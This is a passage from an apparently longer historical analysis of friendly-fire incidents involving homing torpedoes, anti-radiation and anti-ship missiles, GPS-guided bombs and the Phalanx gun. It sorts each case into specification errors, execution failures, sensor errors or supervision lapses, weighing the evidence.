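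Crews had reason to dive quickly, because a T5 that turned back as soon as its homing switched on could reach the U-boat roughly 80 to 100 seconds after launch, or sooner if the U-boat had kept moving forward. The outward run took 30 to 40 seconds, a half-circle at the 80-yard turning radius that the Americans measured took about 20, and the return took another 30 to 40. A crew that took a full minute to reach 30 metres would have had little time to spare.

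Depth protected a U-boat from its own T5 because the torpedo steered only left and right. The U-boat's crew set it to run near the depth of the target's keel, at most about 10 feet below, and it could not follow a submarine down. A U-boat at 30 metres therefore had the same kind of protection that a floor switch gave an American submarine, but the German crew had to dive to get it every time they fired, often with an escort bearing down on them.

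Silence was a second protection, in case the boat was still too shallow. Propeller noise rises steeply with speed. The American analysts found that a surface ship at 7 knots attracted the torpedo from only about one-fifth as far away as a ship at 15 knots, a difference of about 14 dB. The two parts of the advice conflicted, because a boat that dives as fast as possible has to drive its propellers hard while it is still near the surface, when it most needs to be quiet.

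These orders made the crew's behaviour part of the specification. The T5's rule was roughly to steer toward the louder side, which was safe only if the launching boat was deep and quiet. The torpedo's design did not include that condition, and the torpedo had no way to check it. A T5 homing on the U-boat that fired it would be a supervision lapse only if the captain had received the order and had time to dive. Otherwise it would be a specification error.

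### Did any U-boats sink themselves?

The best evidence is of a near miss. Llewellyn Jones reports that on 5 August 1944 U-198 attacked an American-built Liberty ship off East Africa, and its homing torpedo circled back and exploded close by, causing slight damage. He calls it a malfunction, but the torpedo may have steered correctly toward the U-boat's own noise, which would have looked much the same to the crew.

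U-862 reportedly had a similar escape. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of an encyclopedia, it avoided its own torpedo by crash-diving and staying silent. The Royal Australian Navy's *German U-Boat Operations in Australian Waters* confirms that the boat sank five ships on its voyage out to the Far East, which makes the story plausible, but it remains weak evidence without a logbook or a crewman's account to support it.

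U-972 and U-377 both vanished in the North Atlantic around January 1944. Chatterton and his co-authors cite an earlier book in which Jak Mallmann Showell suspects circling torpedoes in both cases. The January order fits the timing of these losses, but a report from another boat that got home could also have prompted it, and German headquarters had noted trouble with acoustic torpedoes as early as 24 September 1943, days after their first use. Nobody survived from either boat, and the divers concede that the cause cannot be known without survivors or wreckage. They also list U-47 among the suspected cases, but it disappeared in 1941, two years before the T5 entered service, so a homing torpedo cannot have caused its loss.

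Coppock hinted that his office knew of five U-boats hit by their own torpedoes, all T5s that struck amidships. Knowing where a torpedo struck would normally require a survivor, a damaged boat that came home or a wreck. He seems to have given the divers no such evidence, so the five cases remain hearsay from a well-placed source.

U-869 at least has a wreck. Divers found it in 1991, about 60 miles off New Jersey and 230 feet down, and took six years to identify it. The official history credits two American destroyer escorts, Howard D. Crow and Koiner, which dropped depth charges there on 11 February 1945. Chatterton and colleagues argue that the escorts attacked a boat that was already on the bottom:

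- Both captains concluded at the time that they were attacking a wreck, and only a little oil came up.
- The damage near the stern looks like the work of a depth charge, but the damage to the control room is far worse. An explosion removed the port side of the hull there.
- The blast also threw open hatches along the whole length of the boat. The divers take this to mean that the hull was still full of air, so the control room must have gone first.

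This is a serious case for two separate events, but a weaker one for what caused the first. The hull around the control room is bent outward, and every explosives expert the divers asked said this meant an explosion inside the boat. To reconcile this with a torpedo hit, the divers suppose that the warhead cut through the hull and carried the blast inside. They say the warhead held 600 pounds of explosive, while NavWeaps lists 440. They report no torpedo fragments, and they do not think the evidence is enough to rewrite the boat's history.

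Even if they are right, the wreck cannot show why the torpedo came back, because a T5 with a jammed rudder would leave the same hole as one that homed on U-869's propellers. A jammed rudder would be an execution failure like Tang's, while homing on the submarine's own propellers would be a specification error.

### Foxer, a noise that passed for a ship

The Allies could exploit the T5's use of noise as a proxy for a ship without ever seeing the torpedo. If a ship towed something noisier than its own propellers, that object would match the torpedo's criterion for a target better than the ship did. The British device, Foxer, had two sets of parallel pipes, towed about 200 yards astern and 100 yards apart. Water flowing between the pipes made them strike each other. Each set was about 20 dB louder than a ship, so the ship would sound as loud to the torpedo only if the torpedo was ten times closer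 to it than to the pipes.

*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* explains why the British wanted two noisemakers. A torpedo that came from behind and passed over a single noisemaker would then have the ship ahead of it and the noisemaker at its tail, where it was insensitive to sound. A second noisemaker off to the side could draw it away again. Intelligence had warned the British about the T5 months before U-boats first used it in combat, on 20–22 September 1943, so work on their two-noisemaker decoy, Foxer, was already well advanced. The Americans judged that one noisemaker would be enough and built a simpler version called FXR.

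In October 1944 the US Navy tested FXR in 20 runs with captured T5s, and it gave good protection, partly by luck. The torpedoes weaved so widely that they never passed straight over the noisemaker, and nobody could explain why until after the war. The sharp peaks in the pipes' noise had upset the steering circuit. A gap of 2 or 3 dB moved the rudder when the sound came from a ship, but close to the pipes it took more than 12 dB, so the torpedo had to swing far off line before its rudder moved.

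It is much less clear how well the noisemakers worked in battle. By the end of the war in Europe, analysts had attributed 51 hits to the T5, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships, and seven of those ships had been towing noisemakers. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many torpedoes steered toward the noisemakers, and those torpedoes usually left no trace. The gear also restricted the ship's movements, interfered with its sonar and gave U-boats early warning of its approach. The Germans responded with the T11, an improved T5 that was less susceptible to Foxer, according to NavWeaps.

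### Scorpion, 1968

The American nuclear submarine Scorpion sank south-west of the Azores on 22 May 1968, killing all 99 men aboard. The US Navy found the wreck that October, about 3,000 metres down. One theory is that a Mark 37 torpedo started up by accident, the crew ejected it, and it then homed on Scorpion.

In principle, the weapon could do that. The Mark 37 was designed to hit submerged submarines, so being submerged would not protect the submarine that fired it. After a straight enabling run, it searched in a circle or a snaking path and homed on noise. At about 700 yards it switched to its own sonar pulses and ignored echoes from anything stationary. An accidental launch could undo the main safeguard, the enabling run, because crews set that run to carry the torpedo toward a known target, and in this case there was no target.

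John Craven, a Navy scientist who helped find the wreck, was the theory's best-known advocate. From recordings made by distant hydrophones, he concluded that Scorpion had been heading east when it broke up, although it was on its way west to Virginia. A crew with a torpedo running in its tube would have had reason to turn around, since the turn should trigger the anti-circular-run device that shuts the torpedo down. The Navy's court of inquiry seriously considered the possibility that Scorpion's own torpedo had sunk it, but could not establish the cause.

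The physical evidence counts against the torpedo theory. Navy structural specialists who studied photographs of the wreck in 1970 did not find the damage they would expect from a torpedo exploding against the hull, and thought an explosion in the submarine's battery more likely. Other analysts of the recordings have disputed the eastward course. Even if Craven was right about the course, a successful turn would have made the torpedo harmless, so the theory also depends on the safety device having failed. The Mark 37 was also poorly suited to attacking fast submarines. Milford cites an unofficial figure of 10 per cent for its chance of sinking or seriously damaging a submarine capable of more than 20 knots, though a torpedo starting beside Scorpion might have done better.

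A battery explosion is the better-supported explanation, but it is not proven. If the torpedo theory were true, an execution failure would have started the torpedo, and its homing rule would then have worked as designed, steering it toward the only submarine in range.

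## Guided missiles and bombs, 1972–2020

Some missiles carry a seeker that picks one signal out of everything it detects, as a homing torpedo does, so they can home in on a friendly target even after the crew has aimed at an enemy. A satellite-guided bomb instead flies to the coordinates it is given. It hits its own side when those coordinates are wrong or when nobody realises that friendly troops are there.

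### How an anti-radiation missile picks a radar

Air forces use anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar transmissions, against the radars that direct anti-aircraft guns and missiles. The main American types have been the Shrike, which entered service in the 1960s, and its faster successor, the HARM. The seeker sends out nothing of its own and works in roughly four steps:

1. The crew points the aircraft toward the radar they want to attack, and the seeker receives pulses from every radar in its field of view.
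2. A filter rejects pulses outside a chosen band of frequencies. For the Shrike, ground crews chose the band before take-off by fitting one seeker rather than another. A HARM can also compare the pulses with stored descriptions of particular radars.
3. If more than one radar passes the filter, the seeker needs a further rule, such as taking the strongest signal.
4. The seeker compares the signal at several antennas and steers toward its source, much as the Mark 24 torpedo steered toward a propeller.

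The designer wants the missile to hit an enemy radar, but the missile homes in on a proxy, a transmission with the right frequency and perhaps the right pulse pattern. Friendly radars often use the same bands, because the frequencies that are good for tracking aircraft are the same for both sides.

Distance causes the same trouble as it does for torpedoes. A radar signal that travels one way, from transmitter to missile, also fades by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Suppose that an enemy radar is 100 times as powerful as a friendly one, an advantage of 20 dB, but is 40 km from the missile while the friendly radar is only 3 km away:

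friendly radar's gain from being closer = 20 × log10(40 ÷ 3) = about 22.5 dB

The friendly radar is then 2.5 dB stronger. These figures are invented, and they do not account for how a radar concentrates its power in a beam. A weak radar pointed straight at the missile can easily produce a stronger signal there than a powerful one pointed elsewhere.

### USS Worden, 1972, and a B-52, 1991

In April 1972, two Shrikes from American aircraft hit USS Worden, a US Navy guided-missile ship, in the Gulf of Tonkin off North Vietnam, killing one sailor. American aircraft were attacking radars on the coast at the time. Worden had powerful radars of its own, and a Shrike could not distinguish a ship's radar from a shore battery's if both transmitted in its band.

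Whether this was a specification error depends on what the aircrew meant to hit. If they fired at a North Vietnamese radar and the seekers locked onto Worden's instead, the missiles applied their targeting rule correctly to accurate readings, and the hit was a specification error. If the crew mistook Worden's radar for an enemy's, they chose the wrong target themselves, which is ordinary friendly fire. A ban on firing Shrikes toward friendly ships would have prevented the first kind of accident, but it would not have helped a crew who did not know the ship was there. Worden could in principle have saved itself by switching off its radars, since a Shrike has no signal to follow once the transmission stops. However, it would have needed warning, and switching off its radars near a hostile coast would have left it more exposed to other threats.

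The best-known case from the 1991 Gulf War has the same ambiguity and much weaker evidence. The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel's Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart A B-52's Tail* describes a HARM fired by an F-4G, an aircraft that specialised in attacking radars. The crew had apparently fired at a real threat on the ground, but the seeker locked on to the radar that aimed the tail guns of an American B-52 bomber. In other versions in the same article, the missile locked on to the bomber's missile-warning radar, or the F-4G crew mistook one of the bomber's radars for an enemy's before firing. In We Are The Mighty's *Why the B-52 bomber no longer activates its tail guns*, the bomber's gunner reported that an Iraqi fighter was tracking them, but the aircraft behind was the F-4G. That article is not a careful source, because it describes the cannon of the B-52H when the bombers that fought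 in the Gulf were B-52Gs with machine guns.

Neither account is an official finding, so the case should not be included in a count, but it illustrates the mechanism well. A tail-gun radar is weak compared with a missile battery's, but it points straight at anything approaching from behind, and at short range that could be enough to attract a missile. According to We Are The Mighty, the incident led to the end of the B-52's tail guns. Whether or not that is right, removing the radar would have been a sound fix, of the same type as making a submarine quieter. The problem still existed in 2003, when an American pilot fired a HARM at the radar of an American Patriot battery.

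### How an anti-ship missile picks a ship

Most radar-guided anti-ship missiles carry their own transmitter. The crew gives the missile the target's expected position, and it flies most of the way with the transmitter off. Near the end it turns its radar on, sweeps an area ahead, and steers toward a return that meets its criteria. The area has to be fairly large because the target keeps moving while the missile is in flight.

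Suppose the radar switches on 10 km short of the expected position and sweeps 15 degrees to either side. At that distance it covers:

half-width = 10 × tan(15°) = about 2.7 km

The weapon could lock on to any ship less than 2.7 km to either side of the target. The Pentagon's directive makes crews responsible for keeping this area, the "acquisition basket," clear.

What happens next depends on the selection rule. A radar echo has to make the journey twice, so it fades by 12 dB for each doubling of distance instead of 6. Suppose that an exercise target floats 10 km from the missile, that the ship which put it there is 1 km farther on, and that the ship reflects four times as much radar energy, or 6 dB more:

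ship's loss from being farther away = 40 × log10(11 ÷ 10) = about 1.7 dB

ship's remaining advantage = 6 − 1.7 = about 4.3 dB

A missile that takes the strongest return heads for the ship. The ship's return would be weaker than the target's only if the ship were about 1.4 times as far from the missile as the target is, or 4.1 km beyond the target. A missile that takes the nearest return would choose the target in this case, but it would hit the ship if the ship were closer than the target. Neither rule keeps the ship safe everywhere in the basket, so in practice the ship's safety depends on being outside the basket.

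### Musson, 1987, and Konarak, 2020

On 16 April 1987 the Soviet corvettes Musson and Vihr were practising anti-aircraft fire in the Sea of Japan with an anti-submarine ship. Missile boats launched two target missiles, and one hit Musson. The corvette sank in water 2,900 metres deep, 33 nautical miles off Askold Island. Naval Today's *Russia* (2012), a report on the Pacific Fleet's wreath-laying 25 years later, gives 39 dead and 37 rescued. The fleet's commemoration of its own dead is good evidence that a target missile sank the ship. The cause depends on how the missile was guided, and the commemoration is not much evidence about that.

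If the target missile still had a working seeker, it may have treated Musson as a target, and whoever left the seeker on had removed the exercise's only safeguard. If the missile was only flying a set course, it hit Musson because the corvette was in its path and had failed to shoot it down, somewhat as the cruiser Trinidad had zigzagged into the path of its own slow torpedo. Switching off the seeker before launch would have prevented the accident in the first case but not in the second, where the obvious fix is a course that passes well clear of the ships. Even without an explosive warhead, a target missile can start a serious fire because it arrives at high speed with fuel on board.

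The evidence on the Iranian support ship Konarak is better, though it consists mostly of short official statements. On 10 May 2020, a missile from the frigate Jamaran struck the ship while it was taking part in an exercise near the port of Jask, in the Gulf of Oman. The armed forces announced 19 dead and 15 injured. *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020) identifies the missile as a Noor, also known as the C-802. Konarak seems to have stayed afloat, despite that title and a similar claim from Iran International. The armed forces reported that it had been towed ashore for "technical investigations".

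Konarak's job was to put out the practice target. According to state television, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *19 dead as Iran warship hit by friendly fire in tense Gulf* (2020), the ship moved the target into place without "creating enough distance between itself and the target". Iran International's *Iranian Navy* adds that the missile reportedly locked on to Konarak for that reason. An anti-ship missile would be expected to do this if it found a real ship beside a practice target, so there is no need to assume a malfunction.

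State television implied that Konarak's crew was at fault, but Jamaran's crew decided when to fire. In the example above, a ship moving at 15 knots would need about nine minutes to get 4.1 km beyond the target. If Jamaran's crew knew where Konarak was, waiting a few more minutes would have prevented the hit, and the accident was a supervision lapse. If Konarak's crew had reported their ship clear when it was not, Jamaran's crew lacked the information they needed, and the lapse was by Konarak's crew. The navy did not publicly explain which had happened. Davar (2020), in *What Led to the Killing of 19 Iranian Sailors by Friendly Fire?*, noted two days after the accident that the navy had remained silent about the reasons.

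Konarak's case is harder to call a specification error than the T5 torpedo's, though one could argue that a missile which attacks any ship in the area has a poor rule for finding enemies. A U-boat captain had to dive quickly after firing in combat to make the T5's assumption true, while the crews in the Gulf of Oman had a planned exercise, a known target position and no enemy pressing them.

### The bomb of 5 December 2001

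The JDAM (Joint Direct Attack Munition) is an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that steers it by satellite navigation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* reported that the bomb should land within 13 metres of the chosen point and had worked in 95 per cent of drops. The article also reported that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile from the 2,000-pound version.

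In early December 2001 a team of American Special Forces under Captain Jason Amerine was moving toward Kandahar, the last Taliban stronghold, with Hamid Karzai and several hundred Afghan fighters. They had fought for two days over a village and a bridge north of the city. By the morning of 5 December the fighting had eased, and the men were opening parcels from home when they spotted Taliban on a ridge and around a cave nearby. An Air Force controller with the team began directing air strikes.

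The fullest account of his part comes from Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a Washington Post report that relies on one unnamed senior defence official:

1. The controller used a hand-held GPS receiver to work out the Taliban position for a Navy F/A-18, in degrees, minutes and seconds.
2. A B-52 bomber approached. Its crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so he calculated it again in that format and recorded the result.
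3. The receiver's battery died, and he changed it.
4. The receiver came back on showing the coordinates of its own location. He did not realise this, and passed them to the bomber.
5. The bomb flew to those coordinates.

The bomb landed at about half past nine, among Americans and Afghans on a hilltop. "We were hit by our own bomb," Amerine remembered thinking as the blast threw him into the air. Flying glass cut Karzai, who was meeting advisers in a nearby schoolhouse. He learned the same day that a conference in Germany had named him Afghanistan's interim leader.

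Other accounts agree with the battery explanation but differ on details. Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* reports that the airman failed to re-enter the target's coordinates after the change, which suggests that they had been stored only in the receiver. Loeb's source said he recorded the position before the battery died, which leaves it unclear why he did not consult his record. ARSOF History's *Weapon of Choice*, the Army's history of its special operations in Afghanistan, calls the default a "technological quirk" and attributes this explanation to "initial indications". All three sources may rely on the same early findings, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A spokesman told Loeb in late March 2002 that the military's own investigation was still under review. The battery explanation is probably right, but it rests on officials' summaries.

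The first official statements suggested a different cause. On the day of the bombing, an admiral told reporters that the bomb had exploded about 100 metres from the troops (Rhem, 2001, *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds*). The expected error was only 13 metres, so the bomb seemed to have missed, and a faulty tail kit would have made the case an execution failure. But the later accounts put the explosion directly on the friendly position. The tail kit had worked, and a less accurate bomb might have killed fewer people.

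### How many people died

Three Americans died: Jefferson Davis and Daniel Petithory at once, and Brian Cody Prosser later that day. The Afghan toll is much less certain.

| Source | Afghans killed | Wounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rhem, on the day | not given | 19 Americans |
| Loeb, March 2002 | 5 | 20 Americans, 18 Afghans |
| ARSOF History | at least 6 | 8 or 9 Americans, perhaps 40 Afghans |
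| Los Angeles Times, from local counts | about 25 | nearly 80 casualties in all |

The higher figure deserves more trust than the early official ones. Karzai's brother and one of his bodyguards both told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 had died. The chief spokesman for Central Command, which ran the war, said he had no reason to challenge their figure and admitted, "We do not have good numbers." Helicopters had taken the casualties away quickly, many of the remains could not be identified, and nobody had kept an official list of the Afghans.

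### What the default was for

The receiver was a PLGR, which soldiers called a "plugger". *Precision Lightweight Global Positioning System Receiver*, an appendix to an Army field manual, describes it as a navigation set. It mainly gives the user's own position. The user enters any other location separately as a "way point", and the receiver can store 999 of them and show the distance and bearing to each.

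A lost soldier wants a receiver that starts up showing the user's own position. Returning to the last waypoint would also be dangerous, because someone calling for a medical helicopter after a battery change could send it to the enemy's position.

The same appendix lists close air support and ground-based forward air control among the receiver's uses. In those jobs the user handles two positions at once, their own and the target's, which have the same format and must never be swapped. The two can also look very similar. If a controller is at latitude 31.7500° north and the target is 2 km due south, the target's latitude is only about 0.018 degrees lower, because a degree of latitude is about 111 km.

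| Invented example | Controller's latitude | Target's latitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes and seconds | 31°45′00″ | 31°43′55″ |
| Decimal degrees | 31.7500° | 31.7320° |

If both aircraft had used the same format, the controller could have compared the figure for the B-52 with the one he had given the F/A-18 a few minutes before and noticed that they differed. The change of format hid the discrepancy, because it is hard to see at a glance that 31.7500° and 31°43′55″ differ.

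The bomber's crew were not well placed to catch the mistake either. In the standard brief for an air strike, the controller gives the position of friendly troops as a direction and distance from the target. If the target coordinates are wrong, the troops' stated position is wrong by the same amount, and the brief still makes sense. If the controller had also given the troops' absolute coordinates, they would have matched the target's and exposed the error at once.

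### A bad default or a mistaken operator?

The argument for blaming the operator is that the receiver worked as designed. It correctly showed the user's position on the screen meant for it, and it had a separate place to store targets. A controller who directs a bomb has a duty to know what the coordinates mean, and he could have compared them with his own location before passing them on. On this view the remedy is training, as Loeb's source also concluded: "We need to know how our equipment works".

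Those who blame the default argue that the accident was predictable. Batteries die, especially during long battles. A person under fire who has just calculated a target and sees plausible coordinates on the screen is likely to read them out. A designer who expected forward controllers to use the receiver could have left the screen blank after a restart, or labeled the coordinates "own position", without inconveniencing a soldier who was lost.

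The best evidence for this view is the same official's statement that the event was "an understandable mistake" and not a violation of procedure. Controllers could not have violated a procedure for checking the coordinates after a battery change if none existed. The appendix on the PLGR explains how to set up the receiver and enter way points, but does not warn about changing the battery during a target calculation.

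Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as the system. Considered separately, the bomb followed a sound rule, "fly to these coordinates", with the wrong input, and the receiver gave a correct reading. The fault appears only when the receiver, the controller and the bomber are considered together. Their combined procedure amounts to "attack whatever position is on the screen", and after a battery change the screen shows the controller's own position. Followed exactly, with correct readings, that rule selects a friendly target, so it is a specification error by the definition used here.

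The controller made a mistake that a more wary one might have caught, but the hit counts as a supervision lapse only if he had the information to prevent it. According to the official, he did not know about the default. The classification would change if an investigation showed that his training had covered it.

The counterfactual test does not distinguish between the two views, because any of several repairs would have worked: a label on the screen, a lesson in training, a shared coordinate format, or a rule that bombers refuse any target within a quarter of a mile of a reported friendly position. A label would be more reliable than training, because it works even for people who have never heard of the problem, while training has to succeed with every controller, including the tired ones.

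### What changed afterwards

Loeb's source proposed only training as a remedy. The U.S. Air Force later planned new equipment for ground controllers, the BAO Kit, which was meant to reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops through better displays and by passing data from machine to machine. The plans do not describe these changes as a response to the bombing near Karzai, so the connection is only plausible. A direct link would stop anyone from misreading or mishearing a coordinate. But if its software had taken the receiver's current position as the target in December 2001, the link would have sent the wrong coordinates faster.

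Rasmussen (2007), a staff college thesis by a US Navy commander, concluded that the American services had "yet to reduce the likelihood of mistargeting" despite considerable effort since the 1991 Gulf War. The term covers strikes on both friendly troops and civilians.

### The Gaza Valley, 2014

On 9 June 2014 an American B-1B bomber dropped two guided 500-pound bombs on a ridge in the Gaza Valley, in southern Afghanistan, and killed five American soldiers and one Afghan from the ground force it had come to protect. The coordinates were correct for the place the controller meant to hit, but he was wrong about who was there.

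*Friendly Fire Airstrike in the Vicinity of Arghandab, Afghanistan, 9 Jun 14* (2014), U.S. Central Command's heavily redacted investigation, describes how insurgents fired on an American and Afghan force and six of its soldiers climbed to higher ground to attack them. Word of the move did not properly reach the commander or the controller, who saw muzzle flashes on the ridge and took them for the enemy's. The soldiers wore infrared strobes, small flashing lights that mark friendly troops for anyone with the right equipment. The controller asked the aircraft's crew whether they could see any strobes with their sensor, and they answered "negative IR strobes". He then went ahead with the attack.

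The sensor was a Sniper pod, a high-definition camera system for finding targets, and it could not detect the strobes. They emit infrared light just beyond visible red, which night vision goggles can pick up, while a thermal camera responds to the much longer infrared waves that warm objects give off. The crew also tried goggles, but Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014) puts their limit at about 7,000 metres for these strobes. An aircraft 4 km above the soldiers would have had to be within about 5.7 km of them horizontally for the crew to see the strobes.

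Central Command called the crew's answer a "false negative". A small calculation shows how much harm such an answer can do. Suppose that the controller thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the flashes came from his own side, and that a suitable sensor would detect the strobes of friendly troops 95 per cent of the time. If that sensor shows none:

chance of friendly troops = (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) = about 0.6 per cent

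The Sniper pod shows no strobes whoever is there, so:

chance of friendly troops = (0.10 × 1) ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1) = 10 per cent

The answer should not have changed the controller's estimate of the risk, but someone who trusted the pod would have estimated it at about one-eighteenth of its actual level.

That trust was widespread. *Why not the B-1 instead of the A-10* (waveshaper, Harpy and Vetter, 2014), a thread on a pilots' forum, discusses a passage that appears to come from the investigation and describes a "pervasive belief" that the pod could detect strobes. All four of the bomber's crew shared this belief, as did other aircrews, controllers and many ground units, and the relevant manuals did not mention that the pod could not detect strobes. Ordinary use could not easily correct the belief, because most strikes have no friendly troops at the target, and a sensor that cannot detect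 strobes then correctly shows none. To find the fault, a crew would have had to point the pod at troops whose strobes they knew were on.

The investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on people. *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident* (Stars and Stripes, 2014) quotes their report as finding that key personnel "collectively failed to effectively execute the fundamentals". *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that investigators found the deaths could have been avoided if the team had understood its equipment, used standard tactics and communicated effectively. According to *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018), a television report later revived the argument that the pod was really to blame, and B-1 crews defended it. They had a point, because the pod was never designed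 to detect strobes, and the F-15E, F-16 and A-10 carried the same pod and had the same limitation. But that is also a reason for concern, since crews of those aircraft could have given the same worthless answer.

The six men would probably have survived if the pod had been able to detect strobes, if someone had radioed that they had moved uphill, or if the crew had known to reply that their sensor could not see strobes. The best single label is sensor error. Strobes are a simple friend-or-foe signal, and the attack went ahead because the pod did not detect them. The failure to report the move looks more like a supervision lapse, since the soldiers who moved knew where they were going, although they may have had little time to report it under fire. The controller and the bomber's crew had authority over the strike but lacked the information that would have led them to stop it.

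By April 2015 the four crew members were flying again, and The Washington Times (2015) reported that none of the airmen or Green Berets directly involved had been relieved of duty or charged with a crime.

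## Automatic guns on ships and on land, 1982–2007

In the Gaza Valley, people picked the target and ordered the strike. A warship under missile attack may have only a few seconds to respond, so navies also use guns that can select a target and open fire without an order. The best known is the Phalanx, an American gun exported to 21 countries.

### How the Phalanx works

The Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels and two radars in a dome above it. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing, it attacks a missile in roughly five steps:

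1. The search radar scans the area around the ship and detects the missile at about 6,000 yards.
2. A computer judges from the track whether the object looks hostile.
3. At about 4,600 yards the tracking radar takes over, because it measures position more precisely. The gun swings round at about 115 degrees a second.
4. At about 2,000 yards the gun opens fire. Early versions fired 3,000 rounds a minute.
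5. The tracking radar follows the outgoing bullets as well as the missile. The computer calculates how close the bullets will pass and shifts the aim to bring that distance to zero.

The last step matters because a tiny error in aim is enough to miss. The bullets leave the gun at 3,650 feet (1,217 yards) per second. Suppose that a missile approaches at 605 knots, or about 340 yards per second. Ignoring air resistance:

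time until bullet and missile meet = 2,000 ÷ (1,217 + 340) = about 1.3 seconds

By then the missile is about 1,560 yards away, and an aiming error of a tenth of a degree makes the bullets miss by almost 3 yards. Naval Gazing cites an estimate that correcting the aim based on the bullets' path makes the gun about ten times as lethal.

The same missile takes about 12 seconds to get from 6,000 yards to 2,000, and 6 more to reach the ship. If a friendly aircraft approaches at that speed, a sailor has those 12 seconds to notice it, identify it and stop the gun from firing.

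### What the criteria leave out

According to public descriptions, the engagement criteria include an object's speed, whether it is getting closer, and whether it could hit the ship. These are a good proxy for an attacking missile because very little else flies fast and low straight at a warship.

None of them concerns identity. The Phalanx does not use IFF, the coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply, probably partly because its designers wanted a gun that the Navy could bolt onto almost any ship and that needed little more than power, cooling water and the ship's course. IFF would also be an imperfect filter, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like a missile, does not reply.

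The criteria also don't account for what is behind the target. Most of the bullets miss and keep going. The Navy's rounds are solid metal darts, first of depleted uranium and later of tungsten, with no explosive to destroy them in flight. Stray rounds are usually harmless over open water. But when the US Army wanted the gun to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars, it could not assume that the area beyond the target was empty, so the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out.

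### What the crew decides

The crew's main decision is often which mode to use, and they may have to make it long before any target appears.

| Mode | What the gun does | What the crew decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standby | Does not fire | When to switch it to automatic |
| Automatic | Selects targets and fires | Whether to override it, within seconds |
| Firing on order | Tracks a target and waits | Whether and when to fire |
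| Surface | Fires at boats under manual control | What to shoot at |

Standby is the safest mode for friendly aircraft, but it can be disastrous for the ship. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Stark's Phalanx was in standby because of the risk of an accidental attack, so it did not fire. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors. All the Phalanx accidents described here are known to have killed one person, so it is easy to understand why a captain in a war zone would prefer automatic mode.

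### Iwo Jima, October 1989

On 11 October 1989, during a routine exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia, fire from the Phalanx gun on the amphibious cargo ship El Paso struck the assault ship Iwo Jima. It killed the Iwo Jima's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor.

The usual explanation is that El Paso's gun hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire. In its first announcement, the Navy confirmed the ships, the gun and the casualties, but did not mention a drone and left open whether bullets or fragments had hit the two men. The explanation is plausible because a drone falling toward a ship can still be moving fast and getting closer.

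A falling target also brings the line of fire down to the level of other ships. Suppose that the gun is 15 yards above the water, the drone is 1,500 yards away, and another ship is directly behind it at 3,000 yards. Allowing for gravity but not for air resistance, a bullet that passes close to the drone continues to the ship and arrives at this height:

height at the ship = 2 × height of drone − 31 yards

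When the drone is 100 yards up, the bullets pass 169 yards above the water and clear any ship. When it is 20 yards up, they arrive 9 yards above the water and hit the hull. A ship that stands 40 yards out of the water is in danger whenever the drone is between about 16 and 36 yards up, and a drone that falls into the sea has to pass through that range.

A rule that stopped the gun after the first hit would have helped, but it would have made the gun less protective against real missiles, because a damaged missile keeps moving and can still spray the ship with debris and burning fuel. Naval Gazing reports that an upgrade in the mid-1980s made the gun stop firing earlier, though the stated benefit was that it could take on more targets before reloading. For an exercise, it would have been simpler to keep other ships out of the area behind the drone.

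If the usual explanation is right, the accident was a specification error. The gun tracked the drone's movement correctly and followed its rule, but the rule did not account for a friendly ship beyond the drone. Whether it was also a supervision lapse depends on who knew where Iwo Jima was when the firing began.

### Missouri, February 1991

Sixteen months later, during the Gulf War, four rounds from the frigate Jarrett's Phalanx hit the battleship Missouri off Kuwait. Wikiwand's *USS Jarrett*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, dates this to early on 25 February, when Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the allied ships. One crashed into the sea, and the British destroyer Gloucester shot down the other. Missouri had fired chaff, a cloud of aluminium strips that gives a missile's radar a false target. Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode and reportedly locked onto the chaff.

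The details are uncertain. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* qualifies the chaff story with "allegedly", but also describes a round that went through a bulkhead and lodged in a passageway. Wikiwand reports no injuries, while Naval Gazing mentions one man slightly hurt. Naval Gazing places the accident a few hours after the Silkworm attack, during another missile warning. It acknowledges that most sources disagree, but follows the historian Paul Stilwell, whose account it considers the most detailed. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* is consistent with the later time, since it reports that Jarrett did not fire at the Silkworm because the missile was out of range.

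The distance between the ships also makes the account harder to believe. According to Wikiwand, they were 2 to 3 miles (about 3,500 to 5,300 yards) apart, and the Phalanx normally opens fire at about 2,000 yards, so Missouri was probably behind the gun's target. But a ship fires chaff close to itself, as a decoy for missiles. For the account to be true, the chaff must have drifted well toward Jarrett, the ships must have been closer than reported, or the gun must have fired at unusually long range.

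It is also odd that the chaff met the criteria, because once chaff has spread out, it drifts with the wind, much more slowly than a missile. The gun may have picked it up just after launch, while it was still moving fast, or may have misread its speed. The original Phalanx had a related weakness, since a helicopter's moving blades could make the whole aircraft seem to approach much faster than it was. The first explanation would make the accident a specification error, while the second would mean it began with a sensor error. Only a record of Jarrett's radar tracks could show which is correct.

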